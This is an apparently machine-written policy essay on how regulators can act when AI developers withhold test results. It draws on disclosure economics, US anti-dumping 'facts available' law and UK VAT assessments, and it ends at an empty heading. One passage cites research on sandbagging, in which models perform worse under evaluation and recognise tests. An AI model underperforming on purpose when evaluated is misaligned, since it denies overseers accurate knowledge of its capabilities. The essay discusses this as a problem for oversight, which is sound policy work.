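# How overseers should act when an AI developer withholds information

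## What it means to withhold information, and what an overseer can do

An AI developer is a company or laboratory that trains AI models. An overseer is a body that supervises the developer, such as a regulator, a parliamentary inquiry or a government-appointed evaluator. The overseer has to judge, for example, whether a new model is dangerous and whether the developer took the precautions it promised, but the developer holds most of the relevant facts. *Withholding* means not giving an overseer information it needs, whether by refusing, delaying, leaving things out or giving a misleading answer.

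Other authorities faced this difficulty long before AI. When importers leave trade investigators' questionnaires blank or taxpayers file no return, officials have procedures for reaching a decision anyway. Overseers of AI have had much less practice. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of *general-purpose AI models* (the EU AI Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products). It began enforcing the Act only months ago.

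### What the developer knows

Developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model did on their own tests, but much of that information never leaves the company. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, lists this gap among the main obstacles to managing the risks of AI.

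Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for example about biological threats. An overseer who cannot see the data cannot tell whether the developer filtered it. Outsiders also receive so few incident reports that nobody can say how well developers' precautions work, or how consistently developers apply them. The leading companies have models that are more capable than anything the public can use. An overseer who monitors only products on the market will miss *internal deployment*, in which a developer uses such a model inside the company without releasing it.

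Building a copy of the model and studying that instead would be too expensive for an overseer. According to Bengio and colleagues, a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020; on that trend, the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. An overseer may be unable to establish even a single number without the developer's help. Some rules apply only above a threshold of *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), and the developer keeps the records needed to calculate it.

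But some of the information an overseer lacks is unknown to everyone, including the developer. Developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave, and tests before release often fail to show what happens afterward.

### Five ways an answer can fail

Suppose a regulator writes to a developer on 1 March, asking for any test results on whether the developer's newest model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The results are due by the end of the month. This letter is an *information request*, which is a formal demand for documents or answers, with a deadline and usually a penalty for not complying.

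The developer may refuse to hand over the results, saying that they are confidential or that the regulator has no power to ask for them. This is fairly easy for the regulator to handle, because both sides know what is missing and can take the dispute to court.

The developer may also delay. It asks for an extension, then for a clarification of the question, then for another extension, and each request may be reasonable on its own. Meanwhile the model goes on sale, so the results arrive too late to inform the decision to release it. Because the best models improve so much from one month to the next, the results may even describe a model that the developer has already replaced.

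A partial answer is harder to spot. For example, a developer might send the results for the version it sells but leave out a stronger version that it runs internally, or send summary scores without the transcripts behind them. A regulator may notice what is missing if it has good technical staff, but otherwise it probably won't.

A misleading answer doesn't look incomplete, and every figure in it may be true. For example, a developer might report that its model failed 97% of the test tasks, without adding that testers gave the model only one attempt at each task, or that it failed far fewer with twenty attempts. The regulator doesn't know that anything is missing, so it closes the file without using any of its remedies for a missing answer.

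A developer may have nothing to send because it never ran the test. Whether this counts as withholding depends on whether it had a duty to run one. If it had no such duty, "we have not tested for this" is a true and complete answer, even if an unwelcome one. If the developer says nothing, the regulator cannot tell whether it never ran the test or is withholding a bad result, and much of what follows depends on this difficulty.

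### Good reasons for keeping quiet

The *International AI Safety Report* accepts that developers have legitimate reasons to withhold their training data: protecting intellectual property, keeping a competitive advantage, and making the model more secure. Similar reasons apply to test results. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help others do the same, and a full report on a model's biological weapons test might itself be hazardous. But withholding information can also conceal bad practice, and the report gives the example of training on copyrighted or unlicensed material.

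These are mostly reasons against *publication*. They are much weaker reasons against showing the information to an overseer in confidence, but they still apply, because overseers leak, suffer break-ins and lose staff to rival companies. An overseer that can keep a secret therefore has a stronger claim to an answer than one that can't.

### What the overseer can do about it

An overseer in this position can compel, estimate, presume, restrict or punish. It will often do several of these at once.

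To *compel* is to force disclosure, for example by repeating a request with a daily fine attached, inspecting the premises, or summoning an executive. Compulsion suits refusal and delay, where the information exists and the overseer knows it does. It doesn't help when the developer never ran a test, unless the overseer also has the power to order one.

When a party does not supply an answer, an overseer can *estimate* it from other evidence. The resulting value is an *independent estimate*. In trade law, *facts available* means the substitute evidence an authority relies on when a party does not supply its own. Estimation is also one of the few defences against a misleading answer, because an overseer that has its own figure can notice when the developer's is odd.

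To *presume* is to fill the gap with an assumption, either through a default rule or an adverse inference. A *default rule* sets out in advance what the overseer will assume, or what will happen, if information is missing, regardless of why it is missing. An *adverse inference* is a judgement in a particular case, where the overseer chooses, from the conclusions the evidence allows, one that is unfavourable to the party that withheld the information. Unlike an independent estimate, which aims at the most likely value, an adverse inference deliberately leans against that party, partly because the withholding is itself a clue and partly so that nobody benefits from it.

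An overseer can also *restrict* what the developer may do until the factual question is resolved, by delaying a release or barring a service from the market. The overseer only has to claim that it cannot tell whether the model is dangerous. This addresses the risk more directly than any other option on the list. However, it also harms an innocent developer the most, and a bar on sales doesn't affect a model the company uses internally.

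Finally, the overseer can *punish* the developer for withholding information, whatever that information would have shown. A fine comes too late to help with the current decision, but it may make the developer more likely to comply with the next request. It has to exceed what the developer gains by withholding, or the developer will pay it and keep withholding.

With all five, the overseer can mistake an honest error for concealment, such as when a request lands in the wrong inbox or a question is so vague that an engineer misreads it. The usual protection is *notice and hearing*, in which the overseer tells the party what is missing and what will follow, and lets it answer before the decision. In larger cases, the overseer may send its provisional conclusions, called *preliminary findings*, for comment before making them final.

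### Why silence is evidence

Courts have long treated a party's failure to produce evidence as evidence. In a civil trial in the United States, a judge may direct the jury to assume that documents a party destroyed would have hurt that party's case, because a party would have produced the evidence it controlled if that evidence had helped. American criminal trials are different because the Constitution protects a defendant's silence. Since a 1994 change in the law, English courts may draw an adverse inference if a suspect does not mention a fact during police questioning and later relies on it. The police must warn him of this beforehand.

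In 1981 two economists worked out the implications of the same idea. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds from zero to 100 apples, but only the seller knows exactly how many. He may print the number on the label, print something vaguer such as "at least three", or print nothing, but he may not lie.

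A seller whose box holds 100 apples says so, because no other label would fetch as high a price. Buyers can work this out, so they know that a box without a label holds 99 at most. The seller with 99 then has a reason to label his box, because silence would lump him in with everyone below. Once he does, an unlabelled box holds 98 at most, and the seller with 98 is in the same position. This continues down to zero, so a rational buyer ends up assuming that a box with no label is empty. By the same reasoning, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. Economists call this *unravelling*.

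Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave a more general proof, and he had regulation in mind: a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator is one of his examples of what he named a persuasion game. Let θ be the quality of the product, x the data that the seller holds, and r(x) the report he chooses to make, which may be vague but never false. The seller can always just reveal x. So he will make a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer with an opinion at least as good:

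E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x] for every x.

However, the buyer knows how the seller behaves, so the buyer's estimates must be right on average. Averaged over all the data the seller might hold, both sides of the inequality equal E[θ], the expected quality before the seller reports anything. Since one side is never smaller than the other and their averages are the same, the two sides must always be equal. A vague report therefore never raises the buyer's estimate above what it would have been with the full data.

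Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k of the seller's N pieces of data, which is roughly the situation of an understaffed overseer facing a developer with hundreds of test results. In one equilibrium, the seller reports the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer correctly assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he has seen. An overseer should therefore be much less impressed by excellent results that the developer selected than by the same results from tests that the overseer picked.

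If all this carried over to AI, information requests would be almost unnecessary. Developers with safe models would publish their results, and overseers could infer from the others' silence that their models were unsafe. But the argument makes the strong assumptions that disclosure is free, that the buyer can check what the seller says, and that the buyer knows the seller has the information. Grossman states the last assumption explicitly in the apple example, and Milgrom concedes that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested that one might drop this assumption but left that work to others.

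Ronald Dye objected in 1985, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, that a silent party may have nothing to disclose. A later paper, *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, illustrates this with a seller who runs a test that is sometimes inconclusive. He announces a good result and keeps quiet about a bad one, so when he is silent the buyer cannot tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive. Unravelling then stops partway, and in equilibrium the seller always withholds some information.

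### How much silence should count

A small calculation shows how much rides on Dye's point. Suppose that 20% of models are dangerous, that a share q of developers has run a test which reliably detects the danger, and that only those with a safe result publish it. Suppose too that developers with dangerous models are as likely to have tested as the others. The silent group then contains every dangerous model (0.2 of the total) and the safe models that nobody tested (0.8 × (1 − q)). So the probability that a silent developer's model is dangerous is

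0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8(1 − q)).

For 1,000 developers with one model each, the numbers come out as follows.

| Share that has tested (q) | Silent developers | Dangerous models among them | Probability of danger, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 600 | 200 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 440 | 200 | 45% |
| 0.95 | 240 | 200 | 83% |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 100% |

With no testing, silence is uninformative, so the overseer's estimate stays at 20%. The apple-box argument holds in full only when testing is universal. Perhaps surprisingly, most of the increase comes at high values of q. Raising q from zero to 0.7 adds 25 percentage points, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.95 adds another 38.

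A duty to test therefore makes silence more informative, even if the law adds no duty to publish. It also makes an adverse inference fairer. When q is 0.7, an overseer that treats every silent developer's model as dangerous will be wrong in 240 of 440 cases, which is hard to defend. When q is 0.95, it will be wrong in 40 of 240. An overseer should have some idea of how common the test is before drawing the inference, and should hesitate in an industry where testing is patchy.

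An easier way for the overseer to learn more is to ask the silent developers whether they ran the test. At q = 0.7, 140 of the 440 silent developers tested and got a bad result. The other 300 never tested, and 60 of them have dangerous models. A truthful yes raises the probability that a developer's model is dangerous to 100%, and a truthful no lowers it back to 20%. But a developer with a bad result would want to answer no, so the question is worth asking only if the overseer can check the answer, for instance against computing logs or staff testimony, or can punish a lie severely.

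Confidentiality, by contrast, makes silence weaker evidence of danger. If q is 0.95 but 30% of the developers with safe results keep them private to protect trade secrets, the silent group grows from 240 to 468, and the probability of danger given silence falls from 83% to about 43%. That removes nearly all the benefit of the extra testing. This is a practical argument for a confidential channel to the overseer. Once a developer can show its result to the overseer without showing its rivals, trade secrets become a much weaker explanation for silence, so any silence that remains is stronger evidence of danger.

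The calculation is too favorable to the overseer in two ways. First, real tests miss some dangerous models. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern known as sandbagging, and they warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. If the test missed a quarter of the dangerous models, then at q = 0.95 about 79% of the models in the silent group would still be dangerous, but so would nearly 6% of the models with a published safe result. Second, the calculation assumes that testing is unrelated to danger, which is doubtful. A developer that is uneasy about its model may choose not to test it, in which case untested models are more dangerous than average and even an honest "we have not tested" should raise suspicion.

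That preference for not looking is why a legislature should pair a duty to disclose with a duty to test. If the law obliges developers to hand over any results they have but doesn't oblige them to produce any, each test becomes a liability, and a nervous developer has reason to run fewer of them. The overseer then gets more candid reports, but about fewer tests.

### Whether people draw the inference

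So far we have assumed that the overseer reasons perfectly. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in the laboratory whether real people are sceptical enough. In their game, a sender held private information and chose whether to disclose it. A receiver then had to act on what the sender disclosed, or on the lack of disclosure. The experimenters also asked the players what they believed about each other, to separate mistaken beliefs from poor choices.

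Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, much as a developer's lawyer might. Unravelling was incomplete, largely because many receivers assumed the withheld information was more favourable than it was and acted on that assumption, at least without repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, a later paper that builds on the experiment, describes the receivers' mistake as partly ignoring the link between what a sender knows and what the sender chooses to show.

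The condition about feedback should worry an overseer of AI, even though regulators have lawyers, time, and a professional habit of suspicion that players in a laboratory game lack. A tax office can audit enough returns to learn what taxpayers who leave a line blank are usually hiding, but an AI regulator deals with only a handful of developers and may never find out what one concealed by not answering a question. In the worked example, an official who infers nothing from silence goes on believing the risk is 20% when the true figure, at q = 0.95, is 83%.

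At least as important, the senders withheld information because they expected to get away with it, and they were mostly right. An overseer that kept its scepticism to itself until the day of the decision would not have changed their minds. If the overseer announces a default rule beforehand, officials don't have to work out what to infer from silence in each case, and the developer knows the consequences of silence while it is still deciding whether to answer.

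## Anti-dumping investigations: deciding on the facts available

Trade officials give this kind of advance warning every time they open an anti-dumping investigation. *Dumping* means selling a product abroad for less than its normal value, which is usually the price the exporter charges at home. If dumped imports injure a domestic industry, the importing country may add a duty equal to the difference, called the *dumping margin* and usually expressed as a percentage of the export price. To calculate it, officials need the exporter's prices in both markets, adjusted for factors such as freight and discounts, and often its production costs too. Only the exporter has those records, and an honest answer may raise the duty on its goods.

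The exporter is also a foreign company, so officials usually can't summon its executives or search its offices, and they must decide by a deadline even if it doesn't answer. In the United States, the Department of Commerce ("Commerce") calculates the margin, and a separate commission decides whether the imports have injured an American industry. According to GAO's *Antidumping and Countervailing Duties* (2022), a report by the audit office of Congress, an investigation typically takes 12 to 18 months. In March 2022 the United States had 657 orders in force against dumped or subsidised goods, affecting imports from 59 countries.

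### Before officials may fill a gap

The international rules are in the WTO's *Agreement on Implementation of Article VI*, known as the Anti-Dumping Agreement. Article 6.8 allows an authority to decide on the facts available if a party refuses access to necessary information, does not provide it within a reasonable period, or significantly impedes the investigation. Under Annex II, as soon as the investigation opens, the authority should specify in detail what information it wants and how the party should set it out. It should also make sure the party knows that, if it does not supply the information, the authority may decide on the facts available, including the claims of the domestic producers who asked for the investigation. Exporters get at least 30 days to answer the questionnaire.

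Under section 1677m of the U.S. Code, *Conduct of investigations and administrative reviews*, a company that cannot supply data in the requested form should promptly say so, explain why and suggest another form. The Commerce Department must then consider whether to relax the request. It must also give any practicable help, particularly to small companies. Anyone who submits facts must certify that, to the best of their knowledge, the facts are accurate and complete.

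If an answer falls short, subsection (d) requires Commerce to tell the company promptly what is wrong and, as far as practicable, to let the company fix or explain it. Commerce may disregard the answers only if the second attempt is also unsatisfactory or is late. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears these cases, treated the notice as a requirement in *Hitachi Energy USA Inc. v. US* (2022). This step catches honest errors but not misleading answers, because officials can only send a notice about a deficiency they have seen.

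Subsection (e), as worded in the U.S. Code (2000), also bars officials from ignoring necessary information merely because it fails some formal requirement. The information must be on time, verifiable, complete enough to be reliable, and usable without undue difficulty, and the company must have done its best. Without this rule, officials could use one missing table as an excuse to throw out the whole file and substitute figures they liked better.

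Officials then verify the company's answers by comparing them with its own books. To do this abroad, an authority needs the company's agreement, and the company's government can object, under Article 6.7 as it appears in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*. A company can therefore refuse, but it then loses the benefit of the answers it has already given, because Commerce must verify everything it relies on in the final determination of an investigation. Before the final decision, officials stop collecting information and give the parties a last chance to comment on anything they haven't yet been able to address.

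### Filling the gap, and leaning against the company

Section 1677e of the U.S. Code, *Determinations on basis of facts available*, sets out in two stages what Commerce does when information is still missing. Subsection (a) requires Commerce to use the "facts otherwise available" whenever necessary information is not on the record, or whenever a party withholds information, misses the deadline, significantly impedes the proceeding or supplies something that officials cannot verify. This applies whatever the reason for the gap. In a case about polyester fibre, for example, Commerce repeatedly asked a Chinese producer, Ningbo, for the prices of its recycled plastic flake by colour. Ningbo said it did not keep records that way. Commerce filled the gap with a neutral substitute, one it had not picked to hurt Ningbo.

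Subsection (b) allows Commerce to draw an adverse inference, but only if it separately finds that the party "failed to cooperate by not acting to the best of its ability". Commerce may then choose available facts that are unfavourable to that party, taking them from the petition (the domestic industry's complaint), its own earlier findings, or anything else on the record. Congress adopted this wording in 1994. According to the official statement accompanying the bill, the purpose was to ensure that a party does not get a better result by failing to cooperate than by cooperating fully.

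A made-up example shows how much depends on which substitute officials choose. A steelmaker exports $100 million of steel sheet a year to the United States. It reports its prices for $80 million of this, on which Commerce finds dumping of $3.2 million, or 4%. It leaves out one product line, galvanised sheet, which accounts for the other $20 million. Customs records give Commerce the value of those imports but not the price at home. If Commerce assigns the missing line a margin of m, the overall margin is

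(3.2 + 20m) / 100.

| Substitute for the missing line | Margin on that line (m) | Overall margin | Duty on $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for other exporters of galvanised sheet | 6% | 4.4% | $4.4 million |
| Highest margin of any exporter that cooperated | 15% | 6.2% | $6.2 million |
| Margin alleged in the petition | 60% | 15.2% | $15.2 million |

Suppose the true margin on galvanised sheet is 40%. A full answer would have produced an overall margin of 11.2%, so the steelmaker saves its customers $6.8 million in duty by leaving the line out if Commerce uses the neutral substitute. Even the adverse 15% figure saves them $5 million. Only the petition's figure makes withholding more expensive than answering. But if the true margin is 2%, a full answer would have produced an overall margin of 3.6%, and the petition's figure costs them an extra $11.6 million for what may have been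 a clerk's oversight. Withholding saves money whenever the true margin is higher than the one Commerce will assign, and Commerce doesn't know the true margin.

The neutral average among exporters that answered is probably too low for those that didn't, because exporters with a high margin on a product have more reason to leave it out. Some upward adjustment would therefore make the estimate more accurate, even before officials add anything for deterrence. But nobody knows how large the adjustment should be, so officials could easily disguise a penalty as an estimate.

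### When a company has not done its best

The leading case on subsection (b) is about a missing conversion factor. In 1998 Commerce was investigating hot-rolled steel from Japan. Nippon Steel sold some of its steel by actual weight and some by theoretical weight, which is estimated from the sheet's dimensions, and Commerce asked for a factor to convert between them. The company replied in December that Commerce did not need one. When Commerce asked again, the company said in January that it never weighed the steel it sold by theoretical weight and could not calculate the factor. In its preliminary determination, published on 19 February, Commerce assigned those sales the highest margin it had calculated. Nippon Steel submitted the factor three days later. The factories had always had the weights, but the company's staff had never asked them.

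Commerce refused the late data and kept the adverse margin. The lower court objected that Commerce had shown only that the company had failed to answer correctly, and after several rounds it ordered Commerce to use the company's own factor. In *Nippon Steel Corporation v. United States* (2003), the Federal Circuit reversed the lower court's decision. It held that a company acts to the best of its ability only if it does the maximum it is able to do. The company need not be perfect, but carelessness and poor record keeping are no excuse.

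Commerce must show two things before it draws the inference. The first is that a reasonable and responsible importer would have known that it had to keep the information. The second is that the particular company failed either to keep the required records or to make its maximum effort to find what was in them. Commerce does not have to prove intent, but the Federal Circuit held that a failure to respond is not enough by itself, and that the circumstances must make it reasonable to expect a fuller answer.

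Much of this would transfer to AI. If a developer's policy staff told a regulator that no test results existed, without asking the team that runs the tests, they would repeat Nippon Steel's mistake, and the regulator would not have to prove that anyone lied. But the objective showing depends on a prior duty to keep records. A regulator can hardly blame a developer for lacking a log that neither the rules nor ordinary industry practice required it to keep. Legislators who want this standard for AI should write the record-keeping duties first.

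The treatment of the late data applies less well to AI. Commerce had the conversion factor ten weeks before its final determination and sent it back. A decent argument for doing so is that if companies could correct their answers after seeing the preliminary result, they would wait and then correct only the ones that hurt them. In a steel case, refusing late data leaves the duty somewhat inaccurate. But an AI regulator that sent back a late, genuine report of a dangerous capability would lack the information it most needs. It would do better to read the report and penalise the delay separately.

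The law can also limit a company's ability to supply information. In a case two decades later, Commerce drew a partial adverse inference against the same company, Nippon Steel, because it had not supplied sales data from some of its American affiliates. *Commerce Failed to Show Exporter Didn't Act to Best of Ability* (Trade Law Daily, 2024) reports that a judge sent the decision back in October 2024 because Commerce had not properly considered how Japanese law limited the collection of that data. AI developers will raise similar points about privacy law and about contracts with customers or outside testers. An overseer should ask which law or contract prevents disclosure, and whether the developer tried to get permission.

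Sometimes a company's suppliers are the ones withholding information. In a case about solar panels, several independent suppliers of Risen, a Chinese manufacturer, refused to answer Commerce. Commerce used adverse facts to fill the resulting gaps in Risen's own calculation, and Risen went to court. Such decisions assume that a large customer can put pressure on its suppliers. That may be true of a firm that buys most of a supplier's output, but it is much less plausible for a small AI developer that rents computing power from one of the largest companies in the world.

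### How high the rate may go

Investigators are most tempted to take adverse facts from the petition, which is also the least trustworthy source because the exporter's competitors write it. Annex II and the American statute therefore both require some corroboration of second-hand information. Under section 1677e(c), Commerce must check such information, to the extent practicable, against independent sources reasonably at its disposal.

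The Federal Circuit applied this requirement strictly in *Gallant Ocean (Thailand) Co., Ltd. v. United States* (2010). American shrimp producers had complained about imports from Thailand, and Commerce calculated a margin of 57.64% from the highest dumping they alleged. Its own investigation then found margins of 5.91% to 6.82%. In a later review, Commerce sent questionnaires to 145 Thai companies. Gallant Ocean ignored the questionnaire and a second request, so Commerce assigned it the 57.64% rate. The companies that cooperated received rates between 2.58% and 10.75%.

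The court threw out the 57.64% rate. It held that an adverse rate must be a reasonably accurate estimate of what the company's real rate would have been, with some increase built in as a deterrent. This rate was more than five times the highest rate of any company that cooperated, which the judges thought was far more than deterrence needed. Commerce had pointed to a few transactions by other exporters with margins that high, but the judges wanted a rate with "some grounding in commercial reality", and nothing connected those transactions to Gallant Ocean.

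That grounding could be fairly thin. The Federal Circuit distinguished two earlier cases in which it had upheld high rates because they came from the companies' own sales. One rate, 30.95%, matched a single sale. The other, 45.49%, rested on 29 transactions that made up 0.5% of the exporter's American sales in an earlier year. So before 2015 Commerce could already use a company's worst sale against it, but it could not apply an allegation that its own investigation had discredited to a company it knew almost nothing about.

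In 2015 Congress relaxed even this limit, and the U.S. Department of Commerce (2015) applied the new provisions from 6 August that year. Commerce may now use any dumping margin from any stage of the proceedings under the same order, including the highest. It need not estimate what the rate would have been if the company had cooperated, or show that the rate reflects the company's "alleged commercial reality", a phrase plainly aimed at decisions like *Gallant Ocean*. Congress also removed the duty to corroborate a margin that Commerce has applied in a separate stage of the same proceeding. Commerce therefore has to check a doubtful rate only the first time it applies it, and can then reuse it against the next uncooperative company.

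The text still restrains Commerce in one way, because the department is supposed to choose the rate based on its evaluation of the situation that led to the adverse inference. This suggests that a confused company should get a lower rate than a defiant one. The appeals court made a similar point in *BMW of N. Am. LLC v. United States*, where it told Commerce to reconsider whether a rate was unduly punitive given how culpable BMW had been. Commerce then applied the 2015 Act and set a rate of 61.14%, which BMW contested again. Some members of Congress thought Commerce was too lenient. Their *Letter to Penny Pritzker, Secretary, US Department of Commerce* complained that the department was not applying the new provisions on uncooperative companies as Congress had intended.

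### The WTO's answer

The WTO's Appellate Body, its court of appeal, had by then moved in the opposite direction. In 2005 it ruled on Mexican duties on American rice in *Mexico – Anti-Dumping Measures on Beef and Rice*. Mexico's authority had used a margin from the Mexican rice growers' application. The Appellate Body held that an authority may not simply adopt the complaining industry's figure, but must compare the evidence it has and use whatever best replaces the missing information.

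In 2014 the Appellate Body went further in a dispute between India and the United States over duties against subsidies on carbon steel, for which the WTO has a parallel rule on facts available. It held that the substitute must reasonably replace the missing information, with the aim of reaching an accurate result, and that authorities may not choose adverse facts to punish a party. They may consider a party's refusal to cooperate when they decide what the missing information probably showed. The Appellate Body did not rule against the American statute as a whole, because the statute permits adverse inferences without requiring authorities to use them in any particular way. Congress passed its amendments the following year. The Appellate Body has lacked a quorum since December 2019, so it cannot hear appeals, but governments that lose WTO cases can still file them.

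Annex II can seem to support both sides. Its last paragraph says that a party that withholds information may get a less favourable result than if it had cooperated. The Appellate Body reads this as describing what may happen when officials estimate honestly without the party's help. Defenders of the American practice can reply that an honest estimate does not threaten a company whose true margin is higher than the estimate, as the steelmaker's $6.8 million saving shows.

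Both positions make sense in trade, where the authority has no practical way to fine a foreign exporter for ignoring its questionnaire, so a single number has to serve as both the estimate and the penalty. An AI regulator with the power to fine can separate the two. It can record its most accurate estimate, adjusting it against the developer only as far as the evidence from its silence justifies, and fine the developer separately for withholding information. The separation matters because other people will use the estimate. If a regulator declares, as a sanction, that a model can help a novice build a biological weapon, hospitals, police forces and foreign governments may spend money preparing for a threat that nobody has found.

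### Whether companies answer

In American anti-dumping investigations between 1995 and 2002, foreign firms that cooperated faced average duties of 31%, while those that did not faced 87%. Despite this apparently strong incentive to fill in the questionnaire, 37% of firms received margins based on facts available.

One explanation is that Commerce pushes firms into this position by making excessive demands and then rejecting the answers. Blonigen, in *Evolving Discretionary Practices of US Antidumping Activity*, found that the department's discretionary practices played an important part in the rise of dumping margins over time, partly because Commerce changed how it applied them. However, firms' behaviour in 1995–2002 is also consistent with the simpler explanation that many of them decided answering wasn't worth the cost. Lawyers and accountants are expensive. An exporter that sells mostly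 to other countries has little to protect in the American market, and one that expects a ruinous duty whether or not it cooperates has no reason to answer.

If that is right, the 87% figure overstates the penalty for silence, because some of the silent firms would have faced high duties even if they had answered fully. Raising the adverse rate would also have limited effect, because doubling a duty that already shuts an exporter out of the market changes nothing. The same would hold for a developer willing to leave a country, but probably not for one with many paying customers there.

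Individual rates can be far higher than that average. In one case against Chinese exporters, Commerce set an adverse rate of 210.48% for every company that had not shown it was independent of the Chinese government. This rate works as a default, because Commerce presumes that each company is state-controlled until the company shows otherwise.

The rates also affect companies that never refused anything. Commerce often examines only a few exporters and derives a rate for the rest from their results. At one stage of a case about steel nails, it calculated a margin of zero for one exporter, Pro-Team, and an adverse 78.17% for another, Unicatch, then gave the unexamined exporters the average, 39.09%. Trade Law Daily's *CAFC Upholds Use of AFA on Nail Exporter* (2024) reports that in August 2024 the Federal Circuit upheld Commerce's use of adverse facts in that litigation and its use of the petition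 to set the rate. In another nails case, every exporter that Commerce examined had received the adverse rate, so Commerce gave the same rate to the unexamined ones. The Federal Circuit (2024) upheld that too, although the unexamined exporters seem to have had no way to avoid the rate.

Deciding on the facts available takes the government a lot of work. OpenJurist's *Determinations on basis of facts available*, a page on a free legal website, counts 2,066 court decisions that apply section 1677e. Some trade lawyers have complained that Commerce and the courts spend an astonishing amount of effort calculating and defending rates for companies that refused to take part. An AI regulator with a small legal team should expect large developers to contest its inferences at least as hard.

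### What the method needs

Anti-dumping officials need to calculate one number, the dumping margin, and missing information matters only for its effect on that number. They can therefore use substitute figures to finish the calculation. A few questions about AI can be handled the same way, such as whether a model's training compute is above a legal threshold. But an overseer can't use substitute figures to work out whether a developer's safeguards would stop a determined attacker. Errors are also easier to correct in trade, because a government that has charged too much duty can refund it after an appeal.

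Officials also need data from other companies to use in place of what was withheld. More than a dozen Thai exporters had answered the questionnaire in time, so the judges in *Gallant Ocean* could tell that 57.64% was unrealistically high. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and a result from one company's model may reveal little about another's, or even about the same company's next one. An overseer that used a rival's test results in place of those a developer withheld would at least have to show that the two models are similarly capable, and the developer may hold the evidence for that too.

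Finally, Commerce can apply its decision without the exporter's help. It instructs the customs service to collect the duty from the importer when the goods arrive. An overseer of AI has no comparable checkpoint. People can download a model with published weights from a server in another country, and neither a duty nor a bar on sales would affect a developer's internal use of its models.

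## Tax assessment: estimating what was not declared

Anti-dumping officials who get no figures from an exporter often have to use other companies' figures. Tax officials can usually find evidence about the business itself, because a business that hides its sales still buys stock, deposits money in a bank and supports its owner's household. The tax authority estimates the sales from this evidence, calculates the tax and sends a bill. In Britain and India this is called a *best-judgment assessment*. It shifts the burden of proof to the taxpayer, who must pay the bill unless he can show that the figure is wrong.

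### What British officials need before they estimate

Value added tax (VAT) is a tax on sales that businesses collect from their customers and report themselves. Under section 73 of the Value Added Tax Act 1994, if a business files no return, keeps no records that officials can check, or files a return that appears incomplete or incorrect, the tax authority may assess the VAT due "to the best of their judgment". The business then owes that sum, unless the authority withdraws or reduces it or the business wins an appeal.

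The leading decision on those words, *Van Boeckel v Customs and Excise Commissioners*, reported in 1981, concerned a pub. Officials had examined five weeks of trading and applied the results to the whole period of the assessment. The publican complained that they had not investigated enough, and Mr Justice Woolf disagreed. He held that officials need some material on which to base a judgment, and that they must consider it fairly and make an honest attempt at a reasonable figure. But they don't have to do the taxpayer's work for him, because he had the duty to file a return and usually has the information to hand, while officials might need an exhaustive investigation to get it.

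Woolf added that officials would misuse the power if they picked a figure they believed to be more than the taxpayer could possibly owe and left him to argue it down. They therefore have much less scope to deter than American trade officials have when choosing an adverse rate. Section 73 makes an exception when someone files no return, pays the authority's estimate and then fails to file again. The authority may then charge more than it would otherwise think appropriate. This seems sensible, since a taxpayer who pays an estimate without objecting may well have seen that it was too low.

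### A restaurant in Evesham

In *Rahman v Commissioners of Customs and Excise* (2002), the England and Wales Court of Appeal had to decide what happens when an honest estimate is badly wrong. Mohamed Rahman owned the Khayam Restaurant in Evesham. VAT officers visited in November 1994, after the authority learned he had filed no returns for an earlier takeaway business. The officers had only a few hours because he was about to sell the restaurant.

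The officers took Rahman's purchases of alcoholic drinks for a year and added a mark-up for each kind, such as about 117% for wine, which gave drinks sales of £23,410. Drinks made up 14% of what customers spent in six weeks of meal bills, so the officers estimated total sales at £167,214. The VAT due for the year was £29,428, which was £9,897 more than the £19,531 Rahman had declared. The officers assumed that he had under-declared in the same proportion in earlier quarters, which brought the total shortfall to £17,249.

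But the officers had counted some drinks twice, once from the invoice and again from the delivery note. Correcting the purchases reduced the estimated drinks sales by 19% and the bill by 58%, to £7,316.

Rahman argued that an assessment of more than double the right amount could not be anyone's best judgment. Mr Justice Carnwath had rejected a similar argument in the High Court in 1998, at an earlier stage of the same case. He held that a tribunal should not throw out an assessment merely because it would have judged the evidence differently. It would have to find something much worse, such as dishonesty, vindictiveness or a spurious guess by officials. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2002. It found the officers' mistake consistent with an honest and genuine attempt to calculate the tax, so the assessment survived at the lower figure. The judges advised tribunals to concentrate in future on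 how much tax the person owed.

 The court's approach makes sense. If any mistake cancelled the whole assessment, a business with no records would pay nothing whenever an official slipped.

The test is very easy for officials to meet, though. According to a 2003 High Court judgment published by The National Archives, officials assumed that a company called Pegasus Birds hid £4.05 million of sales and declared a little under £0.9 million. VAT on the hidden sales would have exceeded half a million pounds, but the tribunal thought the company owed at most £27,000. In *Pegasus Birds Ltd v Commissioners of HM Customs and Excise* (2004), the Court of Appeal still refused to treat the assessment as void, because the tribunal had not found that the officer failed to make an honest attempt. A taxpayer's main protection is therefore the right to appeal against the amount.

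As the rules stood in 2002, the taxpayer could bring that appeal only after filing the missing returns and paying the tax shown in them. A legislature could apply a similar condition to AI developers, letting them contest an overseer's estimate only after they hand over the test results or records they withheld.

### How a small error becomes a large bill

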